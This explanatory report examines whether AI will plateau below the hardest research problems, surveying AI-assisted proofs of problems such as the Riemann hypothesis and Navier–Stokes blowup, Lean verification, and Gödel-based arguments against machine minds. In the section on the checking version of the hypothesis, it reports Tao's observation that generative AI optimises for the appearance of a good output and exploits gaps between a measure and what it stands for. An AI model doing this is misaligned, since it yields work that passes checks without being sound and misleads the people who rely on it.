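# Whether AI Will Plateau Below the Hardest Research Problems

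## What the plateau hypothesis claims

The plateau hypothesis is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will learn to solve research problems up to some level of difficulty and then stall, leaving the deepest advances to human insight. A plateau is a lasting halt, or near halt, in AI systems' progress toward solving harder problems while developers keep investing in them. The ceiling is the level of difficulty at which progress would halt. Most of the argument concerns mathematics, which has long lists of open problems (stated problems with no known solution), but the hypothesis covers all research.

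Forecasts of AI's wider effects depend on whether the plateau hypothesis is true. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) sets out four scenarios it considers plausible, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists among its uncertainties whether AI will complement or replace human labour. If AI systems stall below the hardest problems, researchers will still have work that nobody can automate, including some of the research that improves AI. If the systems do not stall, forecasters will lose one of the main reasons to expect gradual change.

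### How the systems work

These systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *AI and humanity's long conversation*, by the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026), explains the first stage. Engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Its output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, which start out random. Engineers run huge quantities of text through the network, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the true next tokens would have had a slightly higher probability. This procedure lowers the loss, which is the sum of −log *p* over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the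 network assigned to the token that actually came next.

Predicting text can require knowledge of its subject, as Williamson illustrates with a page from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry in which one symbol of a proof is covered up. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can name the symbol almost with certainty, while anyone else can only guess that it stands for a point. A network that predicts such pages well must therefore have learned some of the mathematics.

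The loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more. Researchers have found that it roughly follows a "scaling law" of the form

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. L∞ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. It is tempting to read this floor as a ceiling on ability, but it limits only how well a model can predict text. How the loss relates to the problems a model can solve is, as Williamson notes, a subtler matter, and nobody has a good theory of it. The scaling law on its own neither predicts a plateau nor rules one out.

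After this first stage, a model imitates the internet, including its errors and insults. Developers then train it further to make it useful. Part of that training now consists of practice on problems where the model is rewarded if its answer passes an automatic check.

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but developers can still get better answers by using more computation on each question. They can let the model write pages of reasoning before it answers, or sample many attempts and keep the best. They can also run the model as an agent, in a loop where it writes code, runs it, reads the result and chooses a next step. Many agents can also divide a problem among themselves, and some can check the others' work for errors.

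Williamson took part in an early and unusually transparent example of this kind of search. He and his colleagues wanted to find large hypercubes (higher-dimensional relatives of the cube) inside a network formed by all the orderings of n objects. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote short programs to build the hypercubes. The system automatically scored each program by the size of the hypercubes it built for n from 10 to 50, and the model then wrote variations on programs it had already seen. Overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program far better than any earlier one, which took the mathematicians several days to understand. The dimension of its hypercubes grows like n log n, within a constant factor of the best possible. Williamson adds that AlphaEvolve does less well on many other problems.

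That search depended on a verifier, which is anything that can reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For proofs, the usual verifier is Lean, a programming language and proof checker that dates from 2013. A person or a model writes the proof as code. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean then checks that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system, so accepting the proof no longer depends on its author's reputation. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they intended, because Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

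### One hypothesis or many

The claim that AI will plateau is too vague to test as stated, but Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) offers a way to make it testable. His "AI Capability Conjecture" is a template: in the near future, some AI tools will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics, at some expense, under some human supervision, and with some success rate and some standard of correctness and quality. Specifying each "some" produces a particular conjecture, and these range from very modest claims to ones that would upend the profession if true.

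Someone who claims a plateau predicts that one of these conjectures will never come true, meaning that AI tools will not reach a particular setting of the parameters however long developers keep investing. Two people can therefore disagree about "the plateau" merely because one is thinking of an unaided model with a $100 budget and the other of a large team of agents with expert supervisors.

Few public claims specify supervision, cost, quality and date as carefully as a bet that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made in March 2025. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1 that by 2030 AI tools would not be able to produce papers on a level with the best few of 2025, autonomously and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. In a statement included in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he says he now expects to lose.

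First Proof, an independent test that Tao describes, provides measurements for the template. Mathematicians contribute research-level problems that they have solved but whose solutions have never appeared online. In the second batch, four AI systems, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026, attempted ten such problems, and expert referees graded the results. On seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. No single system can have done better than seven, because that count combines the results of all four. By contrast, OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computation for its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, according to *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026).

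Controlled tests of this sort are rare. Tao warns that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out how many attempts, how much computation and how much human help a success took. An announced success shows that some setting of the parameters is within reach, but it reveals little about how often the same system fails.

### Four versions

Four versions of the hypothesis cover most of what people have in mind.

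The simplest version of the plateau hypothesis is that AI cannot solve hard open problems at all. Mathematical results refuted this in 2026, most plainly the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which independent mathematicians confirmed with several Lean checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Well-informed people were wrong about this until recently. Williamson admits predicting, as late as two years ago, that language models would not even give useful answers to mathematicians' queries.

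The steering version is that AI can solve such problems, but only if people choose the approach, supply a key idea or turn the system back from dead ends. The strict form of this claim also has a counterexample. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls it the first famous open problem that AI solved with no human intervention after receiving the question. This doesn't rule out a weaker form, in which AI needs steering again as problems get harder. Navier–Stokes might be an example, since all sides agree that the solution built on an approach that two human mathematicians had pioneered.

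The theory version of the hypothesis is that AI can solve problems that people have stated but cannot create new theories. It relies on a distinction between recombination, which joins known ideas in a new way, and concept formation, which introduces a new kind of object that allows the problem to be reformulated. The standard example of concept formation is the work of Évariste Galois, who attached to each equation a group of permutations of its roots and used it to explain why some fifth-degree equations have solutions in radicals and others do not. This version has the most defenders. Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that models lack a mechanism for generating new explanatory hypotheses. Silvère Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that if models only recombine, several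 kinds of invention are out of their reach in principle. Litt, in conversation with Lisha Li in Li and Litt (2026), *Daniel Litt*, makes the milder observation that today's models are still weak at building theories and finding the right questions. Similarly, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) that people solve a problem as part of a larger programme, while the models "don't have broader agendas".

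The checking version of the hypothesis claims that AI will stall only in fields where answers are hard to check, so AI could still overtake people everywhere in mathematics. Tao describes a mechanism that could cause such a stall, although he does not predict one. In his account, generative AI optimises for the appearance of a good output, so it tends to find the gap between a measure and what the measure stands for. A proof checked in Lean leaves almost no such gap, while an argument about the causes of a recession leaves a wide one.

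The theory and checking versions can be hard to tell apart in practice. It takes time for other people to use a new theory and find out whether it is good, so a system that built poor theories might lack the ability to form concepts, or it might only have lacked feedback to learn from. These two problems would need different remedies.

### Limits that bind people too

In all four versions, the full plateau hypothesis also requires a limit that applies to AI systems but not to people, because a limit that stops both would not leave human insight necessary. If no fast method exists for some class of problems, people don't have one either. If an experiment takes ten years, a human team also has to wait ten years. Such limits could well halt AI, but human researchers would be stuck at the same point.

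In his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers describes an attempt, with colleagues at Cambridge, to define how difficult a proof is. They measure it roughly by the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. Since an expert can always do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, they adjust the measure to something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time the reconstruction takes. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be "look for a counterexample", which is nominally a single bit but worth more because most experts believed the conjecture. Gowers suspects that the whole series would be fairly short. He guesses that the proof by which Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely settled a related Erdős problem would have needed a considerably longer one.

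If AI can find only proofs with short hint series, there is a ceiling on what it can prove. But proofs with long hint series are very hard for people to find too, and Gowers concludes that even if progress stalled, people would probably struggle to compete with AI at solving problems. He also expects that people may still do some things more efficiently, but nothing that a model could not do in principle. That advantage would be a reason to use human insight for as long as it lasted, but it would not make human insight indispensable.

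### What a plateau is not

Slower progress is easy to mistake for a plateau because the two may look identical over a year or two. But a system that improves at half the old rate still reaches a given level, only later, so the OECD rightly gives them separate scenarios.

Flat scores on a test can also mislead. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* describes MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The best models scored about 5% when it appeared and over 90% by 2024, with OpenAI's o1 at 94.8%. After that, scores had little room to rise. It is also a mistake to assume that AI will never solve the problems on which it still scores zero. In August 2026 The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had solved no problems in the two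 hardest categories of a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, and that the remaining Millennium Prize Problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. On 8 September OpenAI announced its result on Navier–Stokes, one of those Millennium Prize Problems.

A halt that people choose is not a plateau either. If governments or companies agreed to stop training stronger models, or investors withdrew, AI abilities might level off for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problems. Some of Williamson's colleagues expect the big laboratories to lose interest in mathematics soon. If they are right, AI mathematics might stop improving for years while still far below the limit of what it could achieve.

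Some recent scepticism concerns the value of AI's proofs more than AI's ability to produce them. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight and understanding, and that the AI proofs have not done so. Someone could accept this argument and still expect AI to keep settling harder questions.

### Those who expect no plateau

Several people close to the subject expect AI to keep improving. Gowers bets that AI mathematics is "not about to reach a plateau" and guesses that models will soon be good at building theories too. Aaronson does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks AI has already overtaken people in what is arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

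Williamson puts the case for continued improvement most cautiously, calling it "the most rational hypothesis at the moment". Williamson argues that nobody understands well why the models perform as they do, so nobody can derive their future abilities from theory, and the best remaining guide is the trend in measured performance. The evaluation group METR has found exponential growth in the models' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Expecting this trend to continue is a reasonable default, and the burden is on anyone who predicts a ceiling to say what would cause it. But it is still an extrapolation, and with so little understanding of the models, nobody could promise a warning before the trend broke.

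## Which famous open problems AI has solved, and with how much human help

Any ceiling on AI must lie above the problems it solved in 2026. Those results also test the steering version of the plateau hypothesis, because human help ranged from supplying only the question to having a specialist work with the model for weeks.

| Problem | Open since | Settled in 2026 | Where the approach came from | Main check |
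|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May | The model | Nine outside mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 1934 | September | Two human mathematicians | Lean |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | October | The model, in Anthropic's version | Lean, for OpenAI's version |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | 2009 | Early November | Unclear; an AI research system found the proof | Lean and human readers |
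| Navier–Stokes, with no outside force | 1934 | November | A route that specialists already expected to work | Lean |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | 1859, in its original form | 20 November | A mathematician at first, then increasingly the model | Lean and independent proof checkers |
| VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | 23 November | Unclear | Lean |

### Problems that models solved with little or no steering

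In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid has slightly more than n such pairs. He conjectured that the maximum is not much higher, at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In May, an OpenAI model disproved this unaided by finding a fixed number δ above zero and arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

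The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated in 1999, concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be assigned values that meet every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "x or y or not z". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found algorithms that take roughly cⁿ steps with c well below 2, and the hypothesis was that c cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, which for large n is fewer than cⁿ for every c above 1.

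Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its version on 26 October with a proof in Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about how much quantum computers can gain on problems that have no special structure. It states that if a polynomial in two-valued variables has low degree, stays between 0 and 1, and varies appreciably, then at least one variable has a large influence on its value. This implies that a classical computer can estimate a quantum computer's answer on most inputs by reading the influential variables one after another. On most inputs, a quantum computer therefore cannot solve the problem with exponentially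 fewer readings of the data than a classical computer needs.

The startup Physical Superintelligence proved this conjecture in early November, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed Lean's checks, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who proposed the conjecture, wrote that human experts had also gone through it and understood it.

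Less famous problems show the same pattern. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta Magazine's reporting that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. In late November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which are the cheapest ways to connect all the points of a network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says finding such an algorithm had been a huge open problem for decades. The three researchers wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model anyone can use, had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified and simplified the argument.

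These cases are further evidence against the strict steering claim, but weaker evidence about the hardest problems. Experts understood the 3-SAT and Aaronson–Ambainis proofs quickly, which suggests that the arguments were fairly short. A model might manage a short argument alone but need help with a long one. Most of the information about human help also comes from the companies themselves.

### Navier–Stokes

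The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here ν is the fluid's viscosity and f is any outside force acting on it. Since Jean Leray's work in 1934, mathematicians have wondered whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. Under the official problem statement, an example of blowup counts as a solution even if a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

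Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered the approach that succeeded in September. Tao (2026) explains that it builds a solution in rounds, each of which adds a small, localised, rapidly oscillating correction to the existing flow. The slower motion amplifies the correction exponentially, so that it dominates by the time the next round begins. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work only with forces that were not perfectly smooth.

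Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University extended the method to smooth forces for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity. Tao notes that their arguments contained "significant AI input" and that outside events forced them to publish far earlier than planned. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced its solution of Navier–Stokes itself hours after Buckmaster posted about this work.

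So people devised the strategy, and AI overcame the technical obstacles that had stopped them. AI's contribution was still large. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster compared the episode to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

OpenAI supplied a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later showed that the two do not correspond. The evidence for the theorem is therefore the Lean proof, and anyone who wants to rely on the written one has to check it separately.

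In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the stronger result that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes their strategy as one of the expected paths to this result. They computed an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales and shorter intervals, then used rigorous estimates to show that an exact solution lies close to it. AI did much of the work and Lean confirmed the proof, although Tao thought the paper still needed proper writing. With Matei Coiculescu, the pair also produced a readable proof of the corresponding result for the Euler equations.

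Both solutions fit the weaker steering claim, that AI needs people to suggest an approach to the hardest problems. But the existing literature could explain them equally well. Specialists had already identified promising routes to blowup, and a model with access to that work would probably have followed those routes.

### The generalised Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s for which the sum makes no sense. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859, is that every s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part exactly ½, apart from a known family at the negative even numbers. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Treating a number near x as prime with probability about 1/ln x gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to n, and the hypothesis implies that this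 estimate is off by no more than about √n, up to logarithmic factors. The generalised hypothesis extends the statement to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, whose zeros determine how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

By August, Anthropic had asked an unreleased Claude model to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but as a by-product it improved a bound in a related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model tried 650 ideas without success and then coordinated about 60 subagents. At the time, Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, neither people nor AI had made any progress on it. In October,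 AI proved that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie within 3/8 of the line on which Riemann conjectured they all lie. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis and its generalised form.

Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student. By his account, he chose the starting point, a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for an analogue of the hypothesis. The analogue concerns the number of solutions, N, of an equation over a finite number system. Stepanov constructed an auxiliary function of degree d that is zero "m times over" at every solution, just as (x − 1)³ is zero three times over at x = 1. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so Nm ≤ d, and so N ≤ d/m, a bound that gets sharper as m increases.

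A function vanishes m times at a point when the function and its first m − 1 derivatives are all zero there. The method stalls here for ordinary whole numbers, because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude had found new ideas in a simplified setting, and Alpöge steered the work towards a comparable situation for the real problem. There they tried to replace repeated zeros with theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed chaining together about √X of these lifts to control the primes up to X, where each lift would replace one repetition. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, and he counted tens of moments like it.

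From then on Claude did most of the work. Alpöge admits he had little mastery of the branch of number theory that the later steps required, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). A timeline that Claude compiled for him begins on 6 October, so the main argument took about six weeks, after months of other work together.

A person chose the problem and the analogy, while the model supplied at least one decisive idea and did nearly all the technical work. This account comes from one participant, an employee of the company that built the model. He wrote it within days and warns that he was paraphrasing Claude's own summary where the material went beyond his expertise. However, he gave most of the credit to the model even though he had good reason to emphasise his own part.

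Whether Claude needed Alpöge's guidance is harder to determine. The closest comparison is the failed attempt in August, when the model had the same goal and apparently much less guidance. But the later attempt may also have used a stronger model and far more computation. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) suspects that Alpöge's successes reflect both skill at guiding AI and access to better models, but does not know how much each contributed. Nobody outside the company could have repeated the experiment with a less expert guide.

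### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge released only the Lean code, which is 17.4 million lines long according to Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He and Claude also generated a written version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he considered it unfit to post.

The programmers and mathematicians who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, spent the next day checking the code. Their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifies the proof on four grounds:

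- Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement, with no quiet change to a definition.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last of these mattered because Lean itself had a bug. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, had shown Lean accepting a bogus proof a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's code (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A false proof that exploited a flaw in Lean would be unlikely to get past checkers that other people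 had written from scratch. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of these, nanoda, checked all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors. When Alpöge announced his result, Aaronson also knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that anyone had needed to retract, although several without one had failed.

No human has read all of the code. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that was roughly 230 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines, and passed the same kinds of check. Explaining the argument to people is going more slowly. With the help of three AI models, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard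 of Imperial College London as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Sernau's version shows that most of the original code was unnecessary. This makes it much less plausible that the first version was so long because AI solved the problem by brute force. The proof also draws on a wide range of existing theory. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited by Torres, it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

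### Did a person get there first?

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a report circulated that a human mathematician already had a proof. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that aimed to prove the generalised hypothesis, and described it as "all human, with no AI". Masullo had worked on it for about 12 years, and Brian Conrad, his former supervisor at Stanford, had been reading it closely for months. If the proof had been right, a person would have solved the most famous problem in mathematics before AI did, and in far fewer than 250,000 pages.

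The proof was not correct. About eight hours later, Vakil added a note that several people, with help from AI models, had found problems. The chapter that should have derived the conclusion held only a placeholder, according to the Taiwanese news report *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026). Masullo said the draft was nowhere near ready to submit. Conrad told reporters that a major revision was under way, according to *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社.

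About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, McBurnett reports, and showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The draft does not prove the hypothesis unless someone proves that step by other means.

Persiflage doubted the claim from the beginning because rumours of similar claims by Masullo, about this and several other great problems, went back to around 2017. Some of the ideas may still be useful. According to 羅, the mathematician John Baez thinks the approach is worth understanding even if it fails. 羅 also reports Baez's observation that some AI agents that people had assigned to repair the gaps in Masullo's argument switched midway to using Alpöge and Claude's proof.

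### VP and VNP

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture compares two quantities computed from an n×n table of numbers. The permanent is the sum, over every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, of the product of the chosen entries. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half the terms. The signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant quickly. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the size of any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes it must grow faster than every fixed power of n.

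Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit needs at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, where Ω hides a constant factor, and OpenAI's gives the slightly weaker exponent 5/4, as Aaronson explains. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power nᵏ, because nᵏ equals exp(k log n) and both (log n)^(4/3) and (log n)^(5/4) grow faster than log n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either bound.

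The two proofs appear to use similar techniques. Each shortens or compresses the circuits in a highly non-trivial way, then uses diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the elaborate programme that the computer scientist Ketan Mulmuley developed to attack this question. Both come with Lean proofs.

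Aaronson describes the mathematics but not how much people guided the models, so this result cannot show whether AI needs more steering as problems get harder. It does show that AI can succeed without following the main human research programme. Two companies proved the same theorem on the same day, so neither success was likely a fluke.

### Counting the famous problems

Individual successes could give a false impression of the overall rate, so in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the mathematician Pagel (2026) tried to count how many famous problems had been solved each year since 2015, using Wikipedia's page of unsolved mathematics problems and Claude's help. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved each year, none with a language model. In 2026, ten were solved, plus three that Wikipedia had not yet listed, and all thirteen solutions involved AI.

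Chance cannot easily explain such a jump. If solutions arrived at random at an average of three a year, a year with ten or more would occur about once every 900 years. But the count has several weaknesses. Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide which problems are famous enough to list, and they may be quicker to record a solution that makes the news. Mathematicians can accept a proof with a Lean certificate within days, while referees may take years to check a long human proof, so the count probably under-represents recent human work. The thirteen also include a candidate quantum theory of gravity, which has to be tested by experiment rather than by a proof checker.

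The count has a more basic problem as evidence about the plateau hypothesis, because it gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as any other entry. It measures how many problems AI has solved, not how hard they were. If AI could not solve problems above a fixed level of difficulty but quickly solved all those below it, the count would also rise sharply and only later fall.

### What has resisted

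Of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2003, and AI has helped to solve two. Four remain.

**P versus NP** asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, where "quickly" means in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Most experts believe it cannot, which is written P ≠ NP. The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger form of P ≠ NP, lowered Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. The proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP, then raised it to 96%.

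**The Hodge conjecture** concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. It predicts which of their higher-dimensional features can be built from smaller shapes also defined by polynomial equations.

**The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture** is about elliptic curves, such as y² = x³ − 2. Each curve has an associated function, related to the zeta function, and the conjecture is that this function's behaviour at a single point determines how plentiful the curve's rational solutions are.

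**The Yang–Mills problem** is to rigorously construct the kind of quantum theory that physicists use for the forces inside atomic nuclei, and to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

Yam News reported in late November that OpenAI had published partial results on the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. It listed the mass gap half of the Yang–Mills problem as still open.

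Until November, these four did seem to differ from the problems that AI had solved. The successes on unit distances, Navier–Stokes and 3-SAT, like the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, all came from constructing one thing, such as an arrangement of points, a flow or an algorithm, whereas proving that P ≠ NP requires ruling out every possible fast algorithm. The Aaronson–Ambainis, Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs, which arrived within a single month, also show that something holds in all cases. Before them, a sceptic could reasonably have proposed that AI was good at finding examples but poor at proofs of this kind.

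Another possible explanation is that the remaining problems have known barriers. Complexity theorists have proved that several broad families of argument cannot separate P from NP. One such result, the natural proofs barrier, seemed to apply to Valiant's conjecture too, but Aaronson thinks the new proofs should avoid it because they use diagonalisation. So such a barrier can guide the search for a proof without preventing one. Also, nobody has proved comparable barriers for the other three problems.

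Of the four problems, Yang–Mills has the strongest case for being different in kind, because a solver has to construct the theory before proving anything about it. That is closer to concept formation than any of the successes in the table. If AI solved the other three problems but stayed stuck on Yang–Mills for years, the theory version of the hypothesis would gain some support. But this difference doesn't explain why the other three are still open.

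The simplest explanation is that these four problems are next to be solved. Only weeks have passed since the last success, and the Riemann hypothesis went from no visible progress to a full proof in about three months. The problems left unsolved on any given date will also look special, because the easier ones have already been solved. People have not solved these four either, despite decades of trying, so the fact that they are still unsolved is not evidence of a limit specific to AI. It would be evidence if a person solved one without AI while the models kept failing.

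## Arguments that machines are limited in principle

Some arguments for a ceiling on AI come from mathematical logic and the theory of computation, not from the record of any particular system. Most would apply to every machine, regardless of its training. Such an argument supports the plateau hypothesis only if the limit applies to AI and not to people.

### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system consists of axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them, so a computer can check every derivation. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that for every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

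For any such system F, Gödel constructed a sentence G(F) about whole numbers that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that a proof of G(F) exists, which contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

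The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that no machine can do everything a human mind can:

1. A machine applies definite rules to definite starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F).
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
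4. So the person's mind is not that machine, and the same argument works against any other machine.

Engineers could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged system would have its own Gödel sentence. Lucas argues that a rule for generating new Gödel sentences would not help either, because Gödel's construction also applies to the system that includes the rule.

Step 3 is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and David Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F can prove this too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent. That may be reasonable for a short list of axioms about arithmetic, but the argument needs an F that reproduces the person's own reasoning. Such an F might be as complicated as a brain, and there is no reason to think that anyone could recognise it as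 consistent. If human reasoning does amount to such a system, Gödel's second theorem implies that people cannot prove their own consistency any more than a machine can.

Lucas anticipated this reply. He grants that people contradict themselves, but regards their contradictions as mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them. He also thinks people are entitled to assert their own consistency on informal grounds, because they have to assume it in order to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* answers that we might have to assume we are consistent and still be wrong. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned out to be inconsistent. If informal, fallible arguments for consistency are good enough for people, it is unclear why a machine could not use them too.

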